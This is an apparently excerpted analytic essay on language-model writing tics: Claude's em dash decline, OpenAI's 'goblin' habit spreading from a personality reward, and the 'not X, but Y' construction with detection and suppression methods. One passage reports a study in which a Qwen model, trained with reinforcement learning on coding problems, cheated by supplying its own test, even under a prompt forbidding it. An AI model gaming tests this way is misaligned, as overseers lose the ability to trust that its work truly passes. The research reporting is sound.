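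A simple penalty could produce such an overshoot. Suppose the number of em dashes in an answer follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, and the developer subtracts λ points from the reward for each one. By the formula for the optimum of preference training, the probability of an answer with n em dashes is multiplied by exp(−λn/β) and then rescaled. The result is another Poisson distribution, with mean

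m · exp(−λ/β)

This expression does not include the human rate, so the average keeps falling as the penalty grows. Lowering the rate in Opus 5's chat answers from 15.2 to Freeburg's human average of 3.23 would require λ/β = ln(15.2 / 3.23), or about 1.55. The same penalty would lower the rate in articles from 2.92 to 0.62, well below the human average. To match people in both, the developer would have to set a target for each kind of text and penalize deviations in either direction.

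It is not known whether Anthropic used such a penalty. The measurements don't fit a uniform reduction, because the em dash rate fell about 19-fold in Arena's chat answers and 195-fold in Graphite's articles. The drop may be smaller in chat because some users asked the model to edit text that already contained em dashes, and it kept some of them.

### Fewer em dashes and less natural answers

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is an example of how removing em dashes may do little to improve a model's prose. Artificial Analysis's AA-PersonalityBench compares models' default manner using the same 900 English questions and no system prompt. According to 爱范儿, Fable 5.2 used about one em dash in every 20 answers, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, used 6.4 per answer. The new answers were also 43 percent shorter, but that explains only part of the fall. At the old rate,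 they would still have contained about 3.6 em dashes each.

However, Fable 5.2 had an estimated win rate of only 25 percent against Fable 5.1 in comparisons of natural expression, which suggests that removing em dashes is not enough to make prose sound natural.

The benchmark can't show that removing em dashes made the answers worse, because much else also changed. Fable 5.2 rose from the 36th to the 86th percentile for giving the answer first and from the 60th to the 86th for directness, but fell from the 96th to the 47th on a combined measure of informativeness. Terse answers with less detail may seem unnatural whatever their punctuation. 爱范儿 also doesn't report whether people or another model judged the comparisons, and a model might rate the naturalness of prose differently from a human reader.

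Anthropic has said little about why the em dashes decreased. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* quotes the company as saying that testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier Fable models. According to 爱范儿, Anthropic has not explained which change in training reduced the em dashes. menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”* reports that the company had worked on clarity and on following users' style preferences for Opus 5.5. Druck told Franzen that developers probably have targeted tests for well-known habits, but he was guessing.

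### What took the em dash's place

A sentence usually needs another punctuation mark when its em dash is removed. The substitution is a problem only if the model overuses the new mark too.

Arena's data suggest that Opus 5.5 mostly replaced em dashes with full stops. Its sentences averaged 10.03 words, compared with 12.14 for Opus 5, which means about 17 more sentences in every 1,000 words. Over the same length, it used 14.4 fewer em dashes and 4.5 fewer semicolons, which were an obvious possible substitute. The combined drop of about 19 is close to the increase in sentences, as one would expect if Opus 5.5 ended sentences where Opus 5 had joined them. The replacement is an inference from averages, because nobody has compared the sentences one by one.

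There is only a little measured evidence that models replace suppressed em dashes with en dashes (–). Chambers's five answers from Claude Opus 4.1 contained five en dashes and no em dashes. That is about ten en dashes per 1,000 words, similar to GPT-4.1's rate for em dashes, but the sample is only about 500 words. Chambers saw a similar preference in Claude Sonnet 4, whereas Freeburg counted 8.29 em dashes per 1,000 words in that model's essays, so the choice of dash may depend on the prompt. There is also no evidence that Anthropic had suppressed the em dash in Opus 4.1, which may just have preferred en dashes. Later Claude models in Chambers's test used em dashes freely.

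An em dash count of zero doesn't always mean that a model avoids dashes. In *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, Keleher repeatedly asked 17 models five questions chosen to bring out dashes. Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 en dashes with spaces around them and Llama 4 Maverick used 13, but neither used any em dashes. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the eight Llama models with a perfect record in Chambers's test. However, Freeburg checked the two Llama models in the essay test for en dashes and double hyphens, and found neither.

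Typists traditionally used a double hyphen (--) in place of an em dash. *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, a programmer's blog post, describes Claude switching to this form in the explanatory notes it writes inside programs. The programmer changed from Fable to Opus 5 partway through one session. Fable had written 11 em dashes in comments, and Opus 5 wrote 36 double hyphens. The programmer's other logs showed the same pattern, but Opus 5's chat replies still had as many em dashes as before. These are real counts, but they come from a single user, so they are only anecdotal evidence about Opus 5 in general. Keleher looked for double hyphens in the prose of 17 other models and found none.

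A switch to double hyphens is unlikely to explain the fall in em dashes in Graphite's articles. Druck's definition of the em dash includes double hyphens, so if the counting followed that definition, the switch would not have lowered the count.

Some people also claim, on anecdotal evidence, that newer models invent hyphenated adjectives to hold details they would once have put between dashes. A model might write "a years-in-the-making plan" instead of mentioning the delay in an aside. Chambers's script counted hyphens, but it would not distinguish invented adjectives from ordinary compounds such as "well-known". A proper test would compare the number of hyphenated compounds that aren't in a dictionary before and after em dash use declined.

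menow.fr reports that, in Arena's data, cautious words such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more common in Opus 5.5. These words don't replace em dashes, so their rise may be a separate new tic.

### Why this habit could be removed

The em dash is a single character, so a developer can count it with one line of code, as Chambers did, without judging meaning or context. Developers can use the count to check example answers before supervised fine-tuning, penalize rollouts, or compare two versions of a model before release. Software can also replace the mark in a finished answer, though a crude replacement may leave a comma where the sentence needs a full stop. Other punctuation can do the same job, so a model can stop using the em dash and still express almost everything it could before.

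The habit was also widely known. Users had complained for years, Altman had admitted the overuse, and Arena and Artificial Analysis published counts that anyone could use to compare models. Developers therefore had a precise measure of the habit and a commercial reason to reduce it. The result supports the claim that developers can fix a habit that somebody has named, but this was about the easiest case they could have had.

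Even so, removal took a long time. Claude Opus 4.6 still used 9.09 em dashes per 1,000 words in Freeburg's essays in early 2026, and Opus 5 used 15.2 in chat that summer, well after Altman's announcement. Em dashes had been just as easy to count in 2025, so the delay probably had more to do with Anthropic's priorities, or with the side effects of changing a model's style, than with difficulty finding the habit.

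## Goblins in GPT-5: a reward for one personality that changed the whole model

In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 models began to describe ordinary things as goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Few people would have thought to look for this habit, unlike the em dash, which was widely known by the time developers reduced it. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional personality of ChatGPT. OpenAI could search its own records for the cause, while outsiders could only infer what in training had caused "delve" and the em dash.

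### Two words added to a check

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175 percent more frequent in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent more frequent.

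These figures compare ChatGPT with its own past, not with human writers, so they are not rate ratios. OpenAI also doesn't report how many answers contained the words, so the percentages don't show how noticeable the habit was. The company says only that the frequency did not look especially alarming at the time. It looked for the cause only a few months later, when its staff and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4.

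### The "Nerdy" personality

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which sets the style and tone of its answers through a system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of "goblin".

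Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses shows how far apart the groups were:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per response as all the others. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. The concentration links the mentions to Nerdy, but it doesn't show that training caused them. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, which OpenAI accepts as a partial explanation, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. But the prompt can't explain the third of the mentions that came from responses without it.

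### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying the habit. Using Codex, its coding agent, the company compared reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that contained neither word. Comparing rollouts from the same task removes the influence of topics, such as fantasy games, that draw goblins into many answers.

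The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the versions that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

A neutral reward would favour the creature versions in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but there must have been at least 21, because no smaller number can produce a share that rounds to 76.2 percent (16 out of 21). A fair coin tossed 21 times would land heads at least 16 times in about 1.3 percent of trials. If the company examined dozens of reward signals, one might well have reached that level by chance. But this signal belonged to the personality that the traffic data had already pointed to, so a coincidence is unlikely.

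The comparison can't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself. The reward was supposed to favour playful answers, which are more likely than dry ones to mention goblins, so the word may have appeared in high-scoring answers only because they were playful. Either preference would make goblins more common, but if the reward favours only playfulness, it contains no preference for goblins that a developer could remove.

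OpenAI doesn't explain why the model mentioned goblins rather than, for example, wizards. Under the reweighting formula, a reward can only strengthen a habit the model already has to some degree, and the company says the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers given under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit had spread, it tracked how often the two words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

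The reweighting formula would not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately and leaves answers alone where the reward doesn't apply. Real training, however, changes parameters that all prompts share. Suppose the model's score for "goblin" is the sum of a shared part s and a part l that depends on the system prompt. While the word is rare, its probability is roughly proportional to

exp(s + l)

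Raising s by 1 makes the word about 2.7 times as common under every prompt, while raising only the Nerdy prompt's value of l makes it more common only under that prompt. If training had mainly changed s, the shared part, we would expect the word's frequency to rise by almost the same proportion under every prompt.

With the Nerdy personality, the model mentioned goblins at 78 times the ordinary rate. If both rates doubled, mentions per 10,000 responses would rise from 78 to 156 under Nerdy but only from 1 to 2 elsewhere. A tester who used only the default personality could easily have missed that increase.

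OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. But a different reward that favoured creature words under all prompts would also have produced parallel increases. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward could settle whether that reward was the cause, but OpenAI reports no such run.

### An independent experiment with goblins

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how such habits spread in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used supervised fine-tuning on thousands of example answers that all mentioned goblins. Each training run paired the examples with one fixed system prompt. They then counted the answers that mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others.

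| System prompt in training | Same prompt (%) | Other prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen) | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Llama) | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| A character prompt | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt, then a character prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

The habit spread widely when the model learned it as a helpful assistant, but hardly at all when the model learned it in a special role. One of these roles used the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After the model was trained with that sentence alone, goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under it than under other prompts. On its own, this result would be evidence against OpenAI's account.

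Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences its answers in every role. They suggest that the effects of training spread to every role if it changes this default, but not if it changes only one role. As evidence, they measured how far each of 15 system prompts moved the model's internal activations from their state with no system prompt. For goblins and three other behaviours, the farther the activations moved, the less the behaviour spread (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

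The last row of the table suggests how both accounts could be right. After training on goblins without a system prompt, the models mentioned them in 46.4 percent of answers under the other prompts. Further training in a special role raised this to 68.0 percent. A reward for one personality may therefore spread if the default character already has the habit. GPT-5.4's default character may have had it, because a third of the model's goblin mentions occurred without the Nerdy prompt.

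The comparison with OpenAI's models is loose. The small models learned from examples to mention a goblin every time, which is much cruder than a slight bonus for playfulness. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, which Zhao and colleagues tried only on a different behaviour. They gave Qwen programming problems with a loophole that let it cheat by supplying its own test. Under the programmer prompt used in training, it cheated in 49.8 percent of answers. Under three other prompts, the rate was between 41.8 and 54.7 percent, even though one of them told the model not to cheat. This suggests that reinforcement learning under one prompt can spread a behaviour widely, although a programmer prompt may be closer to the model's default than a playful mentor prompt is.

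### The loop through reused answers

OpenAI's explanation also includes a feedback loop that could carry the tic from one stage of training to the next:

1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of those answers contain a goblin.
3. Training makes such answers more probable, so goblins appear in more rollouts.
4. Developers use some of the rollouts as example answers for supervised fine-tuning.
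5. The model learns to imitate those examples, and the tic becomes stronger.

Supervised fine-tuning on reused answers teaches the model to mention any goblins they contain, even if no reward favors them and nobody chose to include them. If the developer stores the answers without the Nerdy prompt, the model also learns to mention goblins when that prompt is absent. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened.

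Suppose a word appears in a share p of a model's rollouts, and selecting examples for the next version's training data makes it k times as common. If each version reproduces the share in its data, the share after n versions is p · kⁿ as long as the word remains rare. If p is 1 in 10,000 and k is 2, the share reaches 32 in 10,000 after five versions. Removing the reward can lower k to 1, which stops the growth, but the word does not become less common while the old answers remain in the data.

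OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This supports the fourth step, but OpenAI doesn't say how many examples it found or show that they came from models trained with the Nerdy reward. The loop is plausible, but nobody has measured how much it contributed.

### Raccoons, pigeons and frogs

After further investigation, OpenAI identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Counting the word doesn't distinguish a frog in an answer about ponds from a frog that stands for a software bug.

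Wu and colleagues propose a way to handle such cases in the revised version of their paper. For each pattern, they would report the share of answers that contain it and the share in which a reader judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate. The second share would be much smaller than the first for "frog", but closer to it for a real tic. The method needs human judgment for every pattern, so it takes far more work than counting em dashes.

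The other creatures also show the risk of suppressing one word at a time. With a penalty on "goblin" alone, the model could still have made the same joke with a troll or a raccoon. There is no sign that these words arose as substitutes, because OpenAI found them during the same investigation, not after a ban on goblins.

### The repairs and their limits

In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before it answers. The traffic figures suggest that average mentions per response would fall to roughly 34 percent of their earlier level if former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the ordinary rate. The rest of the habit was in the model's parameters, which retiring the personality did not change.

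To address the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes help only models trained afterwards. A word filter also needs a list of words, and it may remove good answers about real pigeons.

OpenAI dropped the reward instead of trying to correct it, which was probably easier. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes how hard it is to reward humour without also rewarding its superficial signs. The researchers put two models in everyday situations, such as sorting a supply closet, and used a third model's estimate of the probability of laughter as part of the reward. They added a check for relevance to the topic, penalties for repetition and screens for format. A fluency score caught shuffled text, but a later combined reward also rejected some witty replies and failed further validation.

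The repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. This model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. The increase is consistent with the feedback loop but doesn't prove that the loop caused it.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the developer prompt. Willison quoted it on 28 April: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. Because it covers all animals and creatures, it also applies to ones that OpenAI had not counted. Engadget's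 *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, who reasoned that developers usually keep such prompts short, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the instruction.

The instruction has no effect outside Codex. Gizmodo describes chat logs that Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted from GPT-5.5 agents running in other software. At least one agent had used "goblin" several times in a day, apparently to mean "thingy", and a member of the Codex team partly confirmed that this was the problem. We can't tell from one user's logs how common the habit was. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins, for users who like the goblins.

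Zhao and colleagues tested a safeguard that might have kept the habit within one personality. They penalized the model for answering differently from the original model when it had no system prompt, measuring the difference as KL divergence. Qwen, trained with a helpful-assistant prompt, still mentioned goblins in 61.0 percent of its answers under that prompt. The penalty cut its rate under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, and Llama's from 50.5 to 6.1 percent.

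This method doesn't require anyone to name a word, so it could also confine tics that nobody has noticed. But it would keep any tics the original model already had in its default answers, and a developer can't use it in stages of training meant to change those answers. It suits training for an optional personality, which is where OpenAI's goblin problem began.

### No count for later models

Counts of creature words in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 would test whether the repairs worked, but OpenAI does not seem to have published them for either model. Mother Jones reported that Altman had joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins".

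OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". Its sample instruction against stock wording lists "delve", "leverage", "genuinely" and closing formulas such as "Bottom Line:", but not goblins or other creatures. Goblins would probably be on the list if they were still a frequent complaint, so this is mild evidence that the repairs worked. The instruction also tells the model to avoid hyphenated compound adjectives and invented labels such as "exact-head checks", which gives some support to the anecdotes about hyphenated adjectives in newer models.

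Other documents don't fill the gap. OpenAI published a note in September 2026 about better wording in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two cheaper models. Wu and colleagues point out that the note contains goals and selected examples but no overall rate for any tic.

### What finding the cause means for the argument

Almost all the evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI, which has not released the rollouts, reward scores or traffic data behind its figures. Outsiders can confirm that the Codex instruction existed and that some users saw goblins, but they can't check the 76.2 percent or the parallel increase without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also had a reason to present the episode as an amusing problem it had solved. But it admits that the habit grew again in GPT-5.5, which makes its account more credible.

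If the account is right, it weakens the strong version of the argument, that no method can eliminate these habits. OpenAI removed a cause, the reward, as well as suppressing the symptoms, so training should no longer favour even the creature metaphors that nobody has listed. A developer could run the same kind of audit without first suspecting a particular word, by comparing how often every word appears in high-scoring and low-scoring rollouts from the same tasks, then reviewing the words that a reward favours most.

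Such a search would produce many false alarms. If it tested 50,000 words at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, it would flag about 2,500 of them by chance. People would also have to rule out harmless words, as they did with "frog". And the search would miss habits that come from pretraining or from example answers written by people. OpenAI says its investigation led to new tools for auditing models, but doesn't describe how they work.

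The way OpenAI discovered the habit supports the weak reading, that fixing a list of known faults is not enough. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped. Users had complained about something else, and a researcher who happened to have seen the word "goblin" asked to include it in the check. The word is also unusually conspicuous, and if the reward had favoured "quietly" or "simply" instead, probably nobody would have asked to include it.

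Timing adds another difficulty. About four months passed between the first count and the retirement of the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. When developers start on a new model before they understand the faults of the last one, even a complete fix can reach users a version late.

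## "It's not X, it's Y": a habit that can be reworded

A writer who says "It's not a staffing problem. It's a planning problem" denies one claim and replaces it with another. Chatbots do this so often that many readers take it as a sign of machine writing. Unlike "goblin" or the em dash, the habit can take many forms, so a developer who suppresses one wording may leave the others untouched.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) classes "It's not X, it's Y" as epanorthosis, in which a speaker returns to a statement to strengthen, soften or withdraw it. *Why ChatGPT writes like that* (Gorrie) treats it as a kind of antithesis, which sets two opposed ideas in parallel phrases, and cites the Bible's "I came not to send peace, but a sword." Pope's "To err is human; to forgive, divine" implies the opposition, but chatbots tend to state it with "not". Gorrie objects mainly to how often chatbots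 use the figure.

### Seven wordings of one correction

The table shows which of seven similar sentences two simple text searches would find. The first search looks for "it's not", and the second looks for "not" followed by "but" in the same sentence.

| Wording | "it's not" | "not … but" |
|---|---|---|
| It's not a staffing problem. It's a planning problem. | found | missed |
| It's not just a staffing problem but a planning problem. | found | found |
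| This isn't a staffing problem. It's a planning problem. | missed | missed |
| It's a planning problem, not a staffing problem. | missed | missed |
| It's a planning problem rather than a staffing problem. | missed | missed |
| It's less a staffing problem, more a planning problem. | missed | missed |
| A staffing problem? No. A planning problem. | missed | missed |

The sentences differ slightly in meaning. "Not just" implies that staffing is part of the problem, while "less X, more Y" only plays down staffing. But a model could use any of them for the same dramatic effect.

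A developer could add more search patterns, but these also produce false alarms. "It did not rain, but we stayed at home" matches the second search but isn't a correction. Boggia tested an Italian detector for "not … but" on 206 short passages in which two people had marked the genuine corrections. It found 52 percent of them, and only 45 percent of its hits were genuine. Genuine corrections made up 82 percent of hits in text written by models and 17 percent in text written by people, who mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. The two people who marked the passages also disagreed often, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

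### When a correction is useful

Suppose a user asks why a computer is slow, and the chatbot answers that the bottleneck is "not the CPU, but disk I/O", meaning the speed of reading and writing files. Ruling out the CPU is useful if the user has already upgraded it without success. It is unnecessary if nobody has mentioned the CPU, and redundant if the chatbot ruled it out two sentences earlier.

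*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied the Mandarin form of the pattern, *bushi X, ershi Y*. It examined whether the context gave a reason to reject X, and whether rejecting it told the reader anything new. Of 307 uses by five commercial models, 45.9 percent passed both tests, 52.8 percent were correct but unneeded, and 1.3 percent were faulty. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned the labels, and the researchers then audited them.

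In a comparison set of human writing, 21 of the 33 uses (63.6 percent) were needed. With so few uses, chance alone would produce a gap this large between people and the models about one time in twenty. The difference in frequency is clearer. The models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did, although the human texts answered different prompts.

Removing only the unneeded uses might not bring the models down to the human rate. People used the construction 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, and the models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. If 45.9 percent of each model's uses were needed, deleting the rest would leave between 1.1 and 4.0 per 10,000 characters. A text search could not reliably identify the unneeded uses, because they can have exactly the same wording as needed ones.

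Human readers don't agree on which uses to delete either. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted "rather than" in research papers on natural language processing (NLP). Its rate rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. Two of the researchers then labelled individual uses without knowing which year they came from. One found 11.5 percent of the 652 uses from 2026 annoying, compared with 1.6 percent of those from 2019. The other found 8.3 percent annoying, compared with none from 2019. Only 13 of the 116 uses that annoyed either reader annoyed both.

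Although only about one use in ten annoys a reader, many papers contain an annoying one because the average paper from 2026 has eight uses. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51 percent of the papers contain at least one use that would annoy the first reader, and 42 percent contain at least one that would annoy the second. Both readers expected the newer uses to annoy them more, but they couldn't apply that expectation to individual examples because they didn't know the dates.

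### How much models overuse the figure

Druck reports that GPT-6 Astra uses corrective framing, a group of phrases that includes "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often as human writers. Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often, and Claude Opus 5 uses the narrower frame "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often. Claude's figures cover much narrower patterns, which may be rare in human text, so they don't mean that Claude has the stronger habit.

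Boggia compared human texts in seven genres with texts by three Claude models: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest. The models also wrote promotional texts, without human texts for comparison. The prompts never mentioned correction or any rhetorical figure. A detector counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y". Counts are given per 10,000 words.

| Genre | People | Claude | Ratio | p |
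|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Promotional text | – | 26.4 | – | – |

The p-value estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large. Boggia obtained it by shuffling the labels "human" and "model" among the passages 5,000 times. Claude overused the figure in speeches and underused it in informal answers, but these results are weak because neither has a p-value below 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007, the threshold under a strict correction for seven comparisons. The human speeches are also old, including some by Jefferson and Lincoln. The overuse in speeches came from Sonnet (37)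 and Opus (46), while Haiku (15) matched the human rate.

The detector's errors could also change these ratios. Nobody has validated the English version. If 17 percent of its hits in human text and 82 percent in model text are genuine, as in the Italian test, the rates for speeches would be 2.5 for people and 27.5 for Claude, a ratio of 11 instead of 2.2. For informal answers, the rates would be 1.4 and 1.1, and Claude's underuse would almost disappear. This calculation ignores the corrections that the detector missed, so it shows only how much the ratios could change.

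Claude's journalism looks entirely human in the table, but Boggia's detector did not count "less X, more Y", which Druck found to be so common in Claude's articles. Both results can therefore be right, though the two studies used different texts and perhaps different Claude versions. A developer who measured only the forms in Boggia's detector would see no problem in Claude's journalism.

### Do raters reward it?

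Boggia attributes the overuse to promotional writing in the training text and to raters who like confident phrasing, but did not test either cause. Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for signs of such a preference in four public datasets of paired answers. In two datasets rated by people, an answer with "rather than" had 37 and 24 percent higher odds of being preferred than one of the same length without it. In two rated by models, the odds were 9 percent higher in one and no higher in the other. The answers may have differed in other ways that raters liked.

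They also had four reward models score the same sentences with and without the "rather than" clause. Sentences with the clause scored higher, even against versions with a neutral clause of the same length. This fits the earlier account of "delve", in which training can turn a small preference on individual answers into a conspicuous habit.

Peng and colleagues had two models compare each answer with a version that kept only Y. Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred the answer with the correction even when the context gave no reason for it, scoring it 0.630 on average, where 0.5 is a tie. When the correction was needed, the score differed by only 0.002. The other judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a weaker preference, but context affected it just as little. A developer who used such a judge to score rollouts would probably make unneeded corrections more common.

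The evidence on training stages is contradictory. Both teams tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage. In Mandarin, Peng and colleagues found that the construction became more common after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO. Zamaraeva and colleagues found no such increase in "rather than" from one stage to the next in English papers the model wrote. Open models are also poorly suited to studying the cause, since ten of the twelve open versions in the Mandarin study used the construction much less than people did.

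### What reduced the figure, and at what cost

Boggia tried five ways to reduce the "it's not X, it's Y" construction in Italian speeches, promotional texts and argumentative essays. The rates below are uses per 10,000 words, averaged over the three genres. The tests used different models and prompts, so each result is comparable only with its own starting rate.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
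| One-line instruction | 42.9 | 15.0 |
| Best of six answers | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the finished answer | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Adapter trained with DPO | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Adapter trained on plain examples | 75.4 | 1.7 |

The instruction told the three Claude models to write affirmatively and to avoid a few named forms. It reduced how often they used "It's not X, it's Y" by 72 percent in speeches, 70 percent in essays and 48 percent in promotional texts, though the last change was not statistically significant. Boggia concludes that it brought the models to roughly the human rate, which is about 14 uses per 10,000 words in speeches and 12 in essays. But Sonnet and Opus fell to zero, while Haiku only halved its rate. If the three wrote equal amounts, Haiku still used the construction about 33 times per 10,000 words in speeches, so no single model matched human writers.

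For the second method, the model wrote six answers and software kept the one with the fewest detected corrections. This needs no training, but it takes six times as much computing and works only if at least one answer is good in other respects. In the rewriting method, the model recast its draft in affirmative sentences in a second pass, which removed every correction the detector could find.

The last two methods trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while the model's own parameters stayed fixed. For a grid of parameters W, the adapter adds the product of two narrow grids, B and A:

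W + α · BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. With a width of 32, B and A together hold 256,000. The factor α sets the adapter's strength after training. At 0 the model is unchanged, and at 1 the adapter has its full effect.

Boggia first trained an adapter with DPO on 570 pairs, each with an emphatic answer and a plain one. The adapter learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but the model used "it's not X, it's Y" slightly more often in new texts. DPO depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so training can succeed by making both answers less probable, as long as the emphatic one falls further. Boggia ran no significance test, so the increase may also be noise.

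Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers worked much better than DPO. It cut the rate by 98 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. This second attempt also had more examples and a larger adapter, so the result doesn't establish that DPO is the wrong method.

At full strength, the adapter nearly eliminated the construction, so Boggia also tested weaker settings. In essays, the rate fell from 51.3 with the adapter off to 12.3 at α = 0.75, close to the human rate. In speeches, it reached zero at α = 0.5. In promotional texts, it rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at α = 0.25 before falling. A developer would therefore need to measure the rate in each genre and choose a separate setting for each.

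None of these tests measured whether the texts kept their meaning. Boggia inspected some of the adapter's outputs and found them coherent and on topic, but a coherent text can still have lost a useful distinction. If the Mandarin figures apply here, almost half of the corrections serve a purpose, and a method that removes 98 percent of them must remove many useful ones.

### Whether the contrast returns in another form

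A count of zero may also mean that the model used a wording the detector doesn't cover. Every form that Boggia's Italian detector counts contains *non* ("not"). A model that switched to *piuttosto che* ("rather than") or *meno X, più Y* ("less X, more Y") would get a perfect score while making the same contrasts. Nobody counted these forms, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the methods reduced the habit or only its best-known wording.

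Zamaraeva and colleagues expect that if a developer suppresses only "rather than", the model will use similar constructions in its place. Their best evidence comes from papers that GPT-6 Sol wrote from the titles and abstracts of real 2026 papers, then revised after a critical review. In the revisions, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94, so their combined rate rose from 3.66 to 3.83.

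The prompts didn't ask the model to avoid either form, so these results don't test suppression. When GPT-6 Sol removed a "rather than", it usually put no other contrast in that sentence, so most of the new contrasts appeared elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 used both forms more often when it revised, which doesn't look like replacing one with the other. It's still reasonable to predict that a model will replace a banned wording with another, but testing this would require banning one wording and counting all the others.

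### OpenAI's instruction against needless contrast

The sample prompt in OpenAI's GPT-6 guide that bans "delve" also addresses this habit. Its list of stock phrases includes "This isn't about X. It's about Y." and the "Question? Answer." format. A separate line bans "contrastive framing such as 'X, not Y' that introduces an unprompted alternative". The prompt also tells the model to state what it will do without adding what it won't do or what will stay the same.

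The ban on unprompted alternatives describes what is wrong with the contrast, so it could cover wordings that nobody has listed. It still lets the model correct an alternative the user has raised, and in this respect it resembles the test Peng and colleagues used. However, the model has to decide whether an alternative is unprompted, and the two judges in their study showed no sign of making that distinction. A model might follow the instruction by dropping all contrasts, as Sonnet and Opus did in Italian, or by avoiding only the example.

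OpenAI gives no figures for the prompt's effect and advises developers to evaluate it with their own model and tasks. The ratio of 12 from Druck's rates describes Astra's habit but doesn't measure how well the prompt suppresses it, because each model wrote only one set of 10,000 articles, presumably without such an instruction. A test would need a second set written with it.

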